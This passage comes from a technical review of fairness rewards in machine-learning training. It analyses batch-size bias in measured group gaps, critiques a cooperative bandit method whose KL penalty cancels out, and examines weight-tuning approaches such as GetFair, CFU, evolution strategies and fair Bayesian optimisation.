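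Suppose groups A and B each have 50 people and a policy approves everyone with probability 0.5. The true gap is 0, but the measured gap D varies between batches, with Var(D) = 0.25/50 + 0.25/50 = 0.01. Some batches favour A and others favour B, and the average absolute gap is about 0.08. Now suppose another policy approves 28 specific people in A and 25 in B with certainty. Its gap is 0.06 in every batch, yet it earns a better shared reward on average than the random policy, whether the reward uses the absolute gap (0.06 against 0.08) or the squared gap (0.0036 against 0.01).

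Whether this is a mistake depends on how the bank will use the policy. If the bank makes these 100 decisions only once, the applicants experience whatever gap the random draw produces, so the shared reward correctly counts it. If the bank will make many thousands of decisions, the random variation averages out and only the true gap matters. The second case is more common, because the batch size is usually a setting of the training algorithm, unrelated to how many loans the bank makes.

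The quantity p(1 − p) is largest at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1, so the extra term pushes each probability towards the nearer end. This makes it easier to replace the trained policy with a fixed cut-off later, because fewer applicants have probabilities close to 0.5. But it works against individual fairness, because it pushes the probabilities of two similar applicants on either side of 0.5 further apart.

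All of this assumes the same applicants in every batch. Most training draws a new batch each time, which adds a second kind of luck. If the applicants are random draws from a large population in which the policy approves shares r_A and r_B of the groups, the extra term averages

r_A(1 − r_A)/n_A + r_B(1 − r_B)/n_B

This formula no longer contains individual probabilities. A policy that approves half of each group by lottery receives the same penalty as one that approves half by a strict rule. The learner can reduce the penalty only by moving the groups' overall approval rates towards 0 or 1, which means approving even fewer applicants if the bank already approves fewer than half.

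This push is small in large batches. If a group has an approval rate of 0.2 and 50 members in the batch, the push is as strong as one from a true gap of 0.006. With 5 members in the batch, it matches the push from a true gap of 0.06, which is large enough to distort how the learner responds to a true gap of that size.

Per-decision credit can also go wrong, because it depends on correctly identifying which group has the higher approval rate. Suppose the true approval rates are 0.525 and 0.475, with 50 people per group. In about 27% of batches, the sampled decisions put the wrong group ahead, and the learner then rewards approvals in the group whose true rate is already higher. A simple precaution is to compare the groups' average approval probabilities, which the policy already provides, instead of counting sampled approvals. This removes the noise from sampling decisions, although the comparison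 still depends on which people are in the batch.

The same caution applies to any curved fairness function. *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the chain rule to functions of several agents' expected returns and replaces the expectations with averages over sampled runs. The resulting gradient estimate is generally biased when the same runs supply both factors in the chain rule, because the errors in the two factors are then correlated. The paper describes the estimate as unbiased, but the bias only shrinks as the number of runs grows.

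### Batch size

The next table repeats the coin-toss example for other batch sizes. The true gap is zero in every row.

| People per group in the batch | Average measured gap | Average squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 0.025 | 0.001 |
| 5,000 | 0.008 | 0.0001 |

The measured gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so making the gap ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many people.

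Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022) studied this problem for smooth penalties in *Metrizing Fairness*. Their models output scores instead of random decisions, so the only randomness is in who enters the batch. They prove that the penalty measured on a batch is, on average, at least as large as the true penalty. If the penalty is strictly increasing and the two groups have identical score distributions, the average is strictly larger unless everyone has the same score, so training penalises the model for a gap that doesn't exist.

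Their remedy for squared distances between groups is to multiply only decisions about different people. Squaring a group's measured approval rate multiplies each decision by every decision in the group, including itself, and the products of decisions with themselves make the square too large on average. If the bank approves two of four people in A, the plain square is 0.25. Both people are approved in 2 of the 12 ordered pairs of different people, so the corrected square is 2/12, or about 0.167.

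The same correction works for a counted gap. In the batch of eight at the start of the section, the plain squared gap is 0.25² = 0.0625. The corrected squares are 0.167 for A and 0 for B, since B has only one approval. Subtracting twice the product of the two rates gives 0.167 + 0 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.25 = −0.083. The estimate from a single batch can be negative, but its expected value over fresh batches is exactly the true squared gap. Using this estimate in the shared reward removes the push towards extreme approval rates, but assigning credit to single decisions is as hard as before.

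Rychener and colleagues tested the correction on a synthetic regression task whose target changed every 2,000 samples, training a small neural network with batches of 4 or 50. With the uncorrected penalty and batches of 4, the error stopped falling after about 500 samples and stayed fairly high. With the same penalty and batches of 50, the error fell more slowly but was still falling after 4,000 samples. With the corrected penalty and batches of 4, the network learned quickly and reached a low error.

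They also trained classifiers on data about drug use from 1,413 people and tested them on another 472. To measure unfairness, they compared the shares of the two groups scoring below each cut-off and took the largest difference. Without a penalty, the classifiers were at least 80% accurate and had an unfairness of about 20%. The uncorrected penalty reduced unfairness considerably, but the results varied a great deal with the batch size, while those with the corrected penalty hardly varied. These experiments used ordinary gradients, so they show the effect of the bias without the extra noise of sampled decisions.

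### Small groups and rare labels

Whether the correction works depends on the size of the smallest group in the batch, which can be tiny even when the batch is large. The correction needs at least two people from each group. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a random batch of 100 people contains nobody from it 37% of the time and exactly one person another 37% of the time, so the correction would work in only about a quarter of such batches.

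Rychener and colleagues handle this by adding people to a batch until each group has at least two. This makes the batch size random, which biases the measured prediction error, so they reweight the errors to compensate. With a fixed dataset, it is easier to draw a set number of people from each group. Rychener and colleagues draw in proportion to the groups' sizes, but a designer could draw more people from a small group and reweight the accuracy term. The extra people make the estimate of that group's approval rate more precise without biasing it.

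However, drawing the same few people repeatedly gives the learner no information about the rest of the group. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) studies how to measure disparities when data on group membership are unreliable. It found that larger samples reduced sampling error but did not change the bias from unreliable membership data. Some groups in its case study, such as American Indian and Alaska Native respondents, often made up less than 1% of the sample. The paper concludes that sampling error will probably outweigh the bias for groups that small. Training with a fairness reward can reduce the measured gap for such a group to zero on the training data and still leave a large gap among new applicants.

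Having many groups makes this problem worse, because a summary such as the largest deviation from the average picks out whichever group deviated most by chance. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) shows that three common summaries, the mean absolute deviation, the maximum absolute deviation and the variance between groups, all overestimate the true disparity on average. It warns that these overestimates can lead to unnecessary adjustments that make a model worse for everyone. A learner trained on such a summary makes the adjustments automatically, whereas a person reading an audit might notice that a group is too small to judge.

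The workshop report gives a correction from 1954 that subtracts the average squared standard error of the groups' results from the variance between groups. Analysts usually replace negative answers with zero, since a variance cannot be negative. This is reasonable in a published audit but unhelpful in a reward, because the estimate is right on average only if it can be negative.

Leaving out the small groups would also make the reward less noisy, and some auditing tools do this. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) argues that this may further marginalise already marginalised people. The effect would be stronger in training than in an audit, because a reward that excludes a group gives the learner no incentive to treat that group fairly.

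Rare labels have the same effect as small groups. If 10% of applicants qualify for a job, a batch with 50 people per group contains only about five qualified applicants from each group, and the equal opportunity gap is computed only from them. Even if the policy approves every qualified applicant with probability 0.5, the measured gap averages about 0.25, as in the first row of the table.

*Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) found this instability in a classifier that predicts people's professions. With samples of 10,000, 20,000, 50,000 and 120,000 people, the test sets contained 41, 115, 334 and 903 predicted surgeons. The gap between men's and women's true positive rates for surgeons usually had the same sign, but it reversed in some of the small samples. A learner rewarded on one of the reversed samples would have favoured the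 wrong sex. For small datasets, the paper recommends group parity, a simpler measure that was more stable in its experiments. But group parity is a form of demographic parity, so it doesn't distinguish qualified from unqualified people. A designer who wants to keep equal opportunity can instead draw a set number of qualified people from each group for every batch.

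## Does the cooperative bandit method of 2020 reward fairness as it claims?

If a fairness measure already gives one number per applicant, a designer doesn't have to divide a gap between groups among individual decisions. Hu and Rangwala built their method, cooperative contextual bandits, around such a measure. But their fairness term has the same value whichever decision the learner samples, so on average it doesn't change what the learner does.

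### The definition and the algorithm

The individual fairness of Dwork and colleagues requires a distance between people, which is hard to obtain. Hu and Rangwala avoid this by comparing each person's prediction with the one the same person would get as a member of the other group. Their "metric-free individual fairness" requires, for a person with features x in group s (coded 0 or 1):

D(P(Y | x, S = s), P(Y | x, S = 1 − s)) < ε

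Here P gives the predicted probability of each outcome, D measures how different two sets of probabilities are, and ε is a small number. Counterfactual fairness, an earlier definition, also changes a person's group, but it needs a causal model to work out which other features would change as a result. Hu and Rangwala keep the other features fixed, so they don't need one.

A single classifier that doesn't take the group as an input always satisfies the paper's definition, because it makes the same prediction for both values of S and the difference is zero. It can still have a large demographic parity gap, approving the two groups at very different rates, because other features often carry information about the group.

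Hu and Rangwala instead train a separate bandit for each group. Each is a small neural network that turns an applicant's features into probabilities of approval and refusal. Training repeats four steps:

1. Pick an applicant from the training data.
2. Feed the applicant's features to both bandits, and draw a decision from the one for the applicant's own group.
3. Compute the reward.
4. Update that bandit with REINFORCE, and leave the other unchanged.

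The reward for decision a is

r(a) = (1 if a is correct, otherwise 0) − λ KL(πₛ(x), π₁₋ₛ(x))

where πₛ(x) is the set of probabilities from the applicant's own bandit and π₁₋ₛ(x) is the set from the other. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities P is from another set Q:

KL(P, Q) = Σₐ P(a) log(P(a) / Q(a))

The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the men's bandit approves a man with probability 0.7, and the women's bandit would approve him with probability 0.5. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.7 × log(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.5), or about 0.082. Hu and Rangwala tried values of λ from 10 to 100, so the penalty would be between 0.8 and 8.2, while a correct decision earns 1.

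### Why the penalty cancels out

The divergence depends on the applicant and on both bandits' probabilities, but not on the decision that the algorithm draws. With λ = 10, the penalty lowers the reward by 0.82 whether the algorithm approves or refuses the applicant. The penalty is therefore a baseline and cancels out on average, as a penalty for last month's gap would.

Suppose the man would repay, so approval is correct. His bandit computes the 0.7 from a score, which we assume passes through a sigmoid. The table shows the update to that score.

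| Reward | Update after approval | Update after refusal | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only (λ = 0) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Published reward, λ = 10 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Published reward, λ = 100 | −2.17 | 5.76 | 0.21 | 3.63 |

The mean update is 0.21 in every row, so the men's bandit becomes more likely to approve him and moves further from the women's bandit. With λ = 100, the learner would need about 700 times as many samples to estimate this update as accurately as with λ = 0.

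Maximising the expected reward would have the opposite effect. The divergence depends on the bandit's parameters, and for λ = 10 the gradient of the penalty is −1.78, which REINFORCE leaves out. Including it gives a total of 0.21 − 1.78 = −1.57, which would lower the approval probability towards 0.5.

Hu and Rangwala prove that their algorithm converges. However, the proof also differentiates the policy's probabilities but not the reward, so it doesn't apply to a reward that contains those probabilities.

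Differentiating the reward automatically would make things worse. Programmers usually implement REINFORCE by minimising −r(a) log πₛ(a|x) while holding r(a) constant. If they forgot to hold it constant, training would also directly increase the divergence between the two bandits, since −log πₛ(a|x) is positive and a larger divergence would lower the loss.

The penalty can still affect training through its noise. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) compared baselines on a problem with three actions earning 1, 0.7 and 0. Two of the baselines gave equally noisy gradients, but some of the 15 runs with the lower one settled on the second-best action, while every run with the higher one reached the best. These runs used natural policy gradient, which rescales each update, so the effect may differ with plain REINFORCE.

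The noise in the bandit method is also proportional to the divergence, so the parameters move most while the two bandits disagree and become steadier as they approach agreement. Training could therefore linger near policies on which they agree, such as giving everyone the same prediction. The penalty may thus have some effect, but this effect would come from noise rather than from learning from a fairness reward.

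### The untested advantage

Hu and Rangwala base their fairness reward on the KL divergence between the two networks' outputs, which is differentiable. They therefore never test the advantage they see in a fairness reward, that it needn't be differentiable. They use a non-differentiable measure, the demographic parity gap, only to choose among trained models.

Replacing the divergence with a non-differentiable comparison of the two bandits wouldn't help. For example, a designer might subtract 1 from the reward whenever one bandit's approval probability is above 0.5 and the other's is below. The rewards for approval and refusal would still fall by the same amount, so the penalty would still cancel out.

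The designer could instead draw a second decision from the other bandit and give a reward when the two decisions match. This non-differentiable reward affects learning because it depends on the sampled decision, but it doesn't favour equal probabilities. If the other bandit approves with probability 0.9, the chance of a match is highest when the first bandit always approves.

### Rewarding the log-ratio instead

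A simple repair is to replace the divergence with the logarithm inside its sum, evaluated at the sampled decision:

r(a) = (1 if a is correct, otherwise 0) − λ log(πₛ(a|x) / π₁₋ₛ(a|x))

For the man in the example, log(0.7/0.5) = 0.336 and log(0.3/0.5) = −0.511. With λ = 10, the penalty now lowers the reward for approval by 3.36 and raises the reward for refusal by 5.11, though its average is still 0.82. The update is −0.71 after approval and −3.58 after refusal, and its mean is −1.57, the correct gradient.

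The log-ratio also contains the bandit's own probability, so REINFORCE again leaves out a term. This time the omission doesn't change the expected gradient, because the missing term is a multiple of the average of ∇log πₛ(a|x), which is zero.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, recommend this estimator for training language models, where a KL penalty keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. To make the estimator less noisy, they suggest subtracting a baseline from the log-ratio, and they describe the exact KL divergence as a near-optimal baseline. So in the repaired method, the KL divergence that Hu and Rangwala used as their fairness penalty would serve as a baseline to reduce noise.

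The correct treatment depends on whether the designer uses the exact divergence or the sampled log-ratio:

| Quantity | Placed in the reward as a constant | Differentiated as part of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact KL divergence | Zero gradient on average | Correct gradient |
| Sampled log-ratio | Correct gradient on average | Zero gradient on average |

The exact divergence is easy to compute for a classifier with two possible decisions, so differentiating the divergence is simpler and less noisy than rewarding the log-ratio. Sampling is more useful for language models, which have too many possible answers to sum over.

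Language-model researchers have made the reverse mistake by differentiating the sampled log-ratio, which gives the KL term an average gradient of zero. Tang and Munos tested this in a small simulation with 100 actions and found that the divergence increased during training, probably because the updates made the parameters drift at random.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained two language models on mathematics problems with this term at four different weights and without it. Where training was stable, the term made little difference to performance. But training was often unstable, including at three of the four weights for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training was stable when the log-ratio was in the reward.

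The bandits may be less prone to instability because their noise shrinks as they come to agree, whereas a differentiated log-ratio keeps adding noise even when the two models are identical.

### Results on public datasets

Hu and Rangwala measured accuracy, the demographic parity gap (which they call discrimination) and consistency. Consistency measures how closely each person's prediction matches the predictions for the most similar people in the data, with a maximum of 1.

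Two models were selected from 40 combinations of λ and network size, one for the smallest gap on validation data and the other for the largest value of accuracy minus the gap. The groups are men and women in Adult, and Black and other defendants in COMPAS.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Logistic regression | 0.8387 | 0.1873 | 0.8307 |
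| Adult | Bandits, smallest gap | 0.7544 | 0.0002 | 0.9999 |
| Adult | Bandits, accuracy minus gap | 0.8165 | 0.0077 | 0.8341 |
| COMPAS | Logistic regression | 0.6878 | 0.2859 | 0.7493 |
| COMPAS | Bandits, smallest gap | 0.4768 | 0.0031 | 0.9960 |
| COMPAS | Bandits, accuracy minus gap | 0.6254 | 0.0145 | 0.7272 |

The models selected for the smallest gap appear to predict the same label for almost everyone. According to the University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*, 76.07% of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, as do 75.22% of those with complete records. Always predicting a low income would therefore be about as accurate as the bandits were.

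Hu and Rangwala also tested each bandit alone on everyone. On all four of their public datasets, one of the two bandits had a gap of 0.0000 and a consistency of 1.0000, the scores of a classifier that makes the same prediction for everyone. On COMPAS, that bandit's accuracy was 0.4749, so it was predicting the less common label. Always predicting the other label would have given an accuracy of about 0.525.

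The 2020 paper found that swapping the two bandits hardly changed the results, and concluded that a user could keep just one of them. But two bandits that both make nearly constant predictions will agree even if the fairness reward has no effect.

The models selected for accuracy minus the gap are harder to explain. On Adult, the accuracy of 0.8165 is 6.2 percentage points above the constant bandit's, so the model must have predicted a high income for at least 6.2% of the people. Yet the rates for men and women differed by less than one point. The COMPAS model is also far more accurate than any constant prediction.

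This could still be a result of model selection. The demographic parity gap, which improved, is part of the selection rule but not of the reward. Consistency hardly changed on Adult and fell slightly on COMPAS. Hu and Rangwala say that these models did not achieve individual fairness.

However, selection may not be enough to explain a gap as small as 0.0077, because two bandits trained separately on men and women, with no effective fairness term, would be free to treat them differently. The code used in the experiments may also differ from the printed algorithm. The argument that the penalty cancels out is based on the printed version, so it may not apply to that code.

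The paper doesn't report the KL divergence either. Its training curves show the total reward rising steadily, so the average divergence must have been less than 1/λ, which is at most 0.1. This doesn't show that the penalty reduced the divergence, since two untrained networks that both give probabilities near 0.5 would also agree that closely.

### A comparison with the differentiable version

Hu and Rangwala's *Towards Fair Educational Data Mining*, also from 2020, allows a more direct comparison. It uses the same definition of fairness and also trains one network per group, but it adds λ times the KL divergence to a cross-entropy loss and differentiates the sum, so the fairness term has a correct gradient.

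The task in both papers is to predict which students at George Mason University will get less than a 3.0 in a course. Both cover five majors, with gender and race as separate sensitive attributes, for ten comparisons. The other methods tested have identical results in both papers, so the data are almost certainly the same. The table shows the averages of the ten results.

| Model | Mean accuracy | Mean demographic parity gap |
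|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.727 | 0.086 |
| KL divergence in the bandit reward | 0.682 | 0.028 |
| KL divergence in the loss | 0.692 | 0.011 |

The loss version had the smaller gap in eight of the ten cases and the higher accuracy in seven. An ineffective fairness term in the bandit would lead to results like these, but other differences between the two versions could also have affected them. The loss version had a second hidden layer, used dropout (a technique that reduces overfitting), and learned from true labels instead of sampled decisions.

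One case, race in civil engineering, also accounts for more than half of the difference in average gaps. The gap there was 0.107 with the bandits and 0.011 with the loss. That major had only 27 African-American students, so the test set for a course would have contained about four. Without this case, the average gaps would be 0.019 with the bandits and 0.011 with the loss.

### The missing experiment

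The obvious test is to train the bandits with λ = 0, using as many runs as the original experiment but varying the random seed instead of λ, and to select a model in the same way. If the selected model on Adult had an accuracy near 0.82 and a gap near 0.008, the fairness reward would have contributed nothing to the original result.

A larger gap would show that the penalty has an effect, but not that it works as a fairness reward. To test whether noise caused the gap, the experimenter could give each applicant the penalty computed for another applicant chosen at random. This would keep the sizes of the penalties but break their link to disagreement about the applicant. A run with the log-ratio reward would show how well a working version of the method can perform.

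The lowest value of λ that Hu and Rangwala list is 10, and nobody appears to have published a run with λ = 0 or a correction to the algorithm. Hu's doctoral thesis may contain one or the other, since it covers both the bandits and the differentiable version, according to George Mason University's announcement of the thesis defence (2020).

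## Can the learner adjust a trained model's weights instead of choosing decisions?

A learner can change the classifier that approves or refuses applicants, instead of making those decisions itself, and receive the changed classifier's fairness as its reward. The fairness term then depends on the learner's action, so it doesn't cancel out as it does in the cooperative bandit method.

*GetFair* (Sikdar, Lemmerich and Strohmaier, 2022) first trains a classifier without any fairness objective, then tunes its parameters with a procedure based on reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues' Comprehensive Fairness-Utility (CFU) framework uses the same training procedure but changes the reward.

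### One episode of tuning

The method needs a second neural network, the tuning network, which reads the classifier's parameters θ and chooses a direction for each one, +1 or −1. If Aₜ is the list of directions at step t, the new parameters are

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + Aₜ × lr × c(t)

where lr is a fixed step size and c(t) is an optional factor that shrinks the steps near the optimum. For a classifier with three parameters, an episode might go as follows:

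1. The episode starts from the trained classifier, with parameters 0.80, −0.50 and 0.10.
2. The tuning network samples the directions +1, −1 and −1. With a step size of 0.05, the parameters become 0.85, −0.55 and 0.05.
3. The changed classifier decides the cases in a tuning set, and the algorithm computes a reward from its fairness and utility.
4. The tuning network reads the new parameters and samples again. The episode ends after a fixed number of steps, or when the classifier's utility reaches a threshold.
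5. REINFORCE updates the tuning network, using the rewards from the whole episode.

This is full reinforcement learning rather than a bandit, because each step changes the parameters that the tuning network reads next.

CFU records the fairness and utility of each classifier it passes through, plots fairness against utility, and keeps the classifiers on the convex hull, the outer edge of the plotted points. The bank would use one of these classifiers rather than the tuning network.

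### Why any measure works, and what limits the method

As with other fairness rewards, the algorithm needs only the measure's value, so it can use any measure. It works with any classifier that has adjustable parameters and doesn't need to differentiate it. Sikdar and colleagues say the method also suits incomplete training data.

The method also avoids two difficulties with rewarding individual decisions. The gap and the action both apply to the whole classifier, so the designer doesn't have to divide the gap among applicants. The randomness is in the parameters, so the classifier can keep a fixed threshold during tuning, and the bank doesn't end up deciding loans at random.

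However, the gap is still flat between jumps. If the steps are too small to move any applicant across the threshold, every choice of directions earns the same fairness reward, so the tuning network learns nothing from that reward.

The learner again has to divide credit, this time among parameters. Suppose a classifier has n parameters that affect the reward equally, and the learner moves each one up or down at random. Moving one parameter changes the reward by some amount g, while moving the others adds noise of about g√n. The learner therefore has to average about n scorings before the noise shrinks to the size of one parameter's effect.

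The largest classifier that Zhang and colleagues tested had hidden layers of 64, 32, 16, 8 and 4 units. With ten input features, it has about 3,500 parameters, so the noise would be about 59 times the effect of one parameter. The tuning network can do better if it finds a pattern that holds for many parameters, but modern language models have billions of parameters.

### Several fairness measures in one reward

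CFU's reward is λF + (1 − λ)U, where F is the average of several fairness scores and U is the average of several utility scores. Before averaging, Zhang and colleagues convert every measure to a score between 0 and 1, with 1 the best:

- If higher values are better, as with accuracy, the score is (x − min)/(max − min).
- If lower values are better, it is 1 minus that fraction.
- If the best value lies in the middle of the range, the score falls from 1 at the best value to 0 at either end. A difference in true positive rates runs from −1 to 1 and is best at 0, so its score is 1 − |x|.

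Putting measures on the same scale doesn't make them independent. Let a be the difference between the groups' false positive rates, and b the difference between their false negative rates. Everyone who deserves approval is either a true positive or a false negative, so the difference in true positive rates is −b. Three common measures then have these scores:

- equal opportunity: 1 − |b|
- average odds: 1 − ½|a − b|
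- error rate balance, which adds the two error rates in each group: 1 − ½|a + b|

Zhang and colleagues prove that the three scores always sum to 1 plus twice one of them. Working through the cases shows that that score is always the lowest. Averaging the three therefore ranks classifiers the same way as taking the lowest score.

Their replacement is the average of 1 − |a| and 1 − |b|, which scores the two gaps separately. The table compares the two averages.

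| False positive gap a | False negative gap b | Average of the three scores | Average of the separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Closing the false positive gap from 0.2 to 0 does not raise the old average, because the equal opportunity score is already the lowest. But when the false positive gap is the larger one, reducing either gap raises both averages. A reduction of 0.1 raises the old average by 0.033 and the new one by 0.05, so at the same λ the new measures also put more weight on fairness in such cases.

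The paper's default reward is 0.5 × (the sum of the two separate scores) + 0.5 × AUC, where AUC measures how well the classifier ranks favourable cases above unfavourable ones. Taken literally, this formula gives average fairness twice the weight of AUC, so λ is 2/3 rather than 1/2, which seems to be the intended value.

### CFU's results

Zhang and colleagues tested CFU on six tasks from four datasets, with logistic regression, support vector machines and neural networks. They counted "win-wins", cases in which both fairness and utility beat the baseline of the Fairea benchmark.

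| Method | Share of win-wins | CFU's lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| CFU | 54.8% | – |
| GetFair | 33.0% | 21.8 |
| Disparate impact remover (edits the training data) | 21.5% | 33.3 |
| Reject option classification (changes some decisions afterwards) | 8.9% | 45.9 |
| Adversarial debiasing (trains against a second model) | 5.9% | 48.9 |

The 37.5% average improvement the paper advertises is the mean of the four differences in the last column, not a relative improvement. The lead over the closest competitor is smaller, at 21.8 points.

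The average also obscures CFU's poor result on a dataset of bank customers with age as the sensitive attribute, where CFU had 18% win-wins and the disparate impact remover had 100%. Another of the six tasks measures gaps between men and women in German Credit, which doesn't reliably record sex.

To test how much the reward matters, Zhang and colleagues ran the same training procedure with 39 rewards. The share of win-wins ranged from 17.4%, for error rate balance combined with the F1 score (a mean of precision and recall), to 54.8% for the default. Rewards like GetFair's reached at most 33.0%, the same as GetFair itself, which suggests that CFU's advantage comes from its reward. The default is the best of the 39 on the tasks used for the main comparison, so its lead would probably be smaller on new tasks.

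All nine rewards that included a new measure reached at least 41.1%, and none of the other 30 exceeded 40.0%. But one of the new measures isn't new. The separate score for false negatives is 1 − |b|, exactly the same as the equal opportunity score, yet the results under the two names are very different:

| Fairness score in the reward | Win-wins with AUC | Win-wins with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "New" false negative score | 54.4% | 45.9% |
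| Equal opportunity score | 30.4% | 26.3% |

Each figure comes from 180 runs, so chance is unlikely to explain differences this large. Something other than the printed reward must have changed between these experiments.

One possible explanation is that the code repeats a misprint in the paper, whose formula for the false negative gap contains false positive rates. Both new measures would then have been the false positive gap. Their results are indeed similar, never more than five points apart when the utility measures are the same. If the code did have this error, the experiments show that rewarding the false positive gap works well, but they did not test rewarding the two gaps separately.

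### Searching the weights without a tuning network

CFU keeps the best classifiers it passes through, so it might find good ones even if the tuning network learned nothing. The natural control is to choose the directions at random and score the same number of classifiers. Zhang and colleagues don't report this control, but earlier work suggests that random directions could do well.

Savani, White and Govindarajulu (2020), in *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks*, multiplied each weight of a trained network by a random number from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. They chose the best threshold for the altered network and scored it, then repeated this from the original weights and kept the highest-scoring version. The score was balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two labels) if the fairness gap was below 0.05, and zero otherwise.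 This search did well on COMPAS, Adult and the bank data, although some networks that met the limit on validation data exceeded it on test data.

Random search did poorly on a larger network that had to recognise smiles in photographs of celebrities. Over three runs, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.53 to 0.59, where guessing would give 0.5. A method that trained a second model to predict the gap, and then followed that model's gradient, reached 0.91 to 0.92. However, the starting network scored only 0.52 to 0.54, so random search had to improve its smile detection as well as its fairness.

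Savani and colleagues also tried a more systematic search, using regression trees to predict which weights would score well. They searched one layer at a time because searching the whole network would have taken too much computation. *FairFLRep* (Openja, Arcaini and colleagues, 2025) narrows the search further. It considers only weights connected to the last layer, and uses ordinary gradients to pick those that contribute most to errors in the disadvantaged group. It then looks for better values with a particle swarm, which repeatedly moves many candidate settings towards the best ones found so far. The user chooses the fairness measure that scores the candidates. Openja and colleagues report fairer results than existing repair methods on four image datasets and four tabular ones, with accuracy preserved.

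**Evolution strategies** search all the weights at once. The algorithm makes N copies of the model, adds random normal noise εₙ to the parameters of each copy, scores the copies, and updates

θ ← θ + α × (1/N) Σ Zₙ εₙ

where α is the learning rate and Zₙ is the copy's reward after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. This is closely related to REINFORCE. If the action is a complete set of parameters drawn from a normal distribution around θ, then the gradient of its log-probability is proportional to εₙ. The noise replaces the tuning network, so there is no second model to train.

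Theory suggests that adjusting weights should work badly for large models. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 analysis in which the amount of exploration needed to adjust weights grows with the square of their number. The amount needed to choose actions depends instead on the size of the action and on how long the reward takes to arrive. A loan decision is a single action with an immediate reward, so by this analysis, choosing decisions should require much less exploration than adjusting weights.

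Their own experiments suggest otherwise. They used evolution strategies to tune language models with up to 8 billion parameters to combine given numbers into a target value. Each update used only 30 noisy copies of the model, while earlier work on much smaller models had used 10,000 or more. One model with 3 billion parameters solved 10.0% of the problems before tuning, 32.5% after the best GRPO run, and 60.5% after evolution strategies. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) likewise describes evolution strategies as competitive with reinforcement learning for tuning language models.

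*Non-linear PCA via Evolution Strategies* (2026) takes one explanation from earlier work: the difficulty depends on how many independent directions affect the objective, not on the number of parameters. Noise in the other directions does little harm. Closing a demographic parity gap may involve only a few directions, since it is enough to raise one group's scores relative to the other's, but keeping the classifier accurate may involve more.

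*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that training a language model from scratch requires large populations of noisy copies. Tuning for fairness is easier because it starts from a trained classifier, but the paper's language-model experiments didn't reward fairness, so a direct comparison with GetFair would be useful.

### Searching hyperparameters or training weights

A designer can search over the training settings instead of the model's many parameters. These settings, called hyperparameters, include the depth of a decision tree and the strength of regularisation, which discourages complicated models. There are usually few hyperparameters, but each trial requires training a new model.

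Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, reduce the number of trials by fitting two statistical models to the results so far. One predicts a setting's performance, and the other predicts its unfairness c(x). The next setting to try is the one with the highest value of

(expected improvement in performance) × Pr(c(x) ≤ ε)

where ε is the largest gap the designer will accept. Suppose one setting has an expected improvement of 0.02 but only a 20% chance of meeting the limit, and another has an expected improvement of 0.01 and a 90% chance. Their values are 0.004 and 0.009, so the algorithm tries the second. Until it finds a setting that meets the limit, it ignores performance and maximises the probability alone.

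Hyperparameters can greatly affect a model's fairness. Among random forests trained on COMPAS, Perrone and colleagues found that accepting an accuracy of 0.67 instead of 0.69 could reduce unfairness from 0.13 to 0.04. They also found that more strongly regularised models tended to be fairer. According to the poster for *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, the method finds a fair and accurate model faster than random search, while ordinary Bayesian optimisation can get stuck among accurate but unfair models.

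Another option is to search over how much each training example counts. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best sets of example weights, and trains a model with each set. On every dataset tested, the evolved weights gave better trade-offs than other weighting methods for at least one combination of performance and fairness measures, but not for all.

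That algorithm keeps a range of trade-offs instead of adding accuracy and fairness together. *Optimizing fairness tradeoffs in machine learning with multiobjective meta-models* (La Cava, 2023) also argues for optimising the trade-off directly, which removes the need to choose λ in advance. Perrone and colleagues prefer a fixed limit when the law already sets one, because searching the whole range uses trials on models that the bank could not use. Their method can also tune the hyperparameters of other fairness methods, which in CFU would include λ and the step size.

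## Is giving some groups larger rewards the same as rewarding fairness?

It is not, although papers on fairness and reinforcement learning often use similar language for both. Suppose a bank approves 80% of the repayers in group A and 60% of those in group B. A designer who wants to help group B might use any of these rewards:

- A **gap reward** subtracts a multiple of the difference between the groups, which is 0.2 here.
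- A **scaled accuracy reward** pays for correct decisions, but pays more for correct decisions about group B.
- A **bias score** rates each answer by itself, for instance by checking the bank's letters for stereotypes.

Only the gap reward compares the groups. The other two can rise while the gap widens.

### Scaling the accuracy reward

Eshuijs and colleagues used scaled accuracy rewards on BiasBios, where the classifier picks a person's profession from a short biography. A correct prediction earns +W and a wrong one earns −W, where the weight W depends on the person's gender g and true profession a. The table shows their four formulas, with the resulting weights for the dataset's 17,236 female and 1,735 male nurses.

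| Weights | Formula | Female nurse | Male nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the majority | minority 1, majority (minority size / majority size) | 0.10 | 1 |
| Raise the minority | minority (majority size / minority size), majority 1 | 1 | 9.93 |
| Equal opportunity | 1 / (2 × P(g given a)) | 0.55 | 5.47 |
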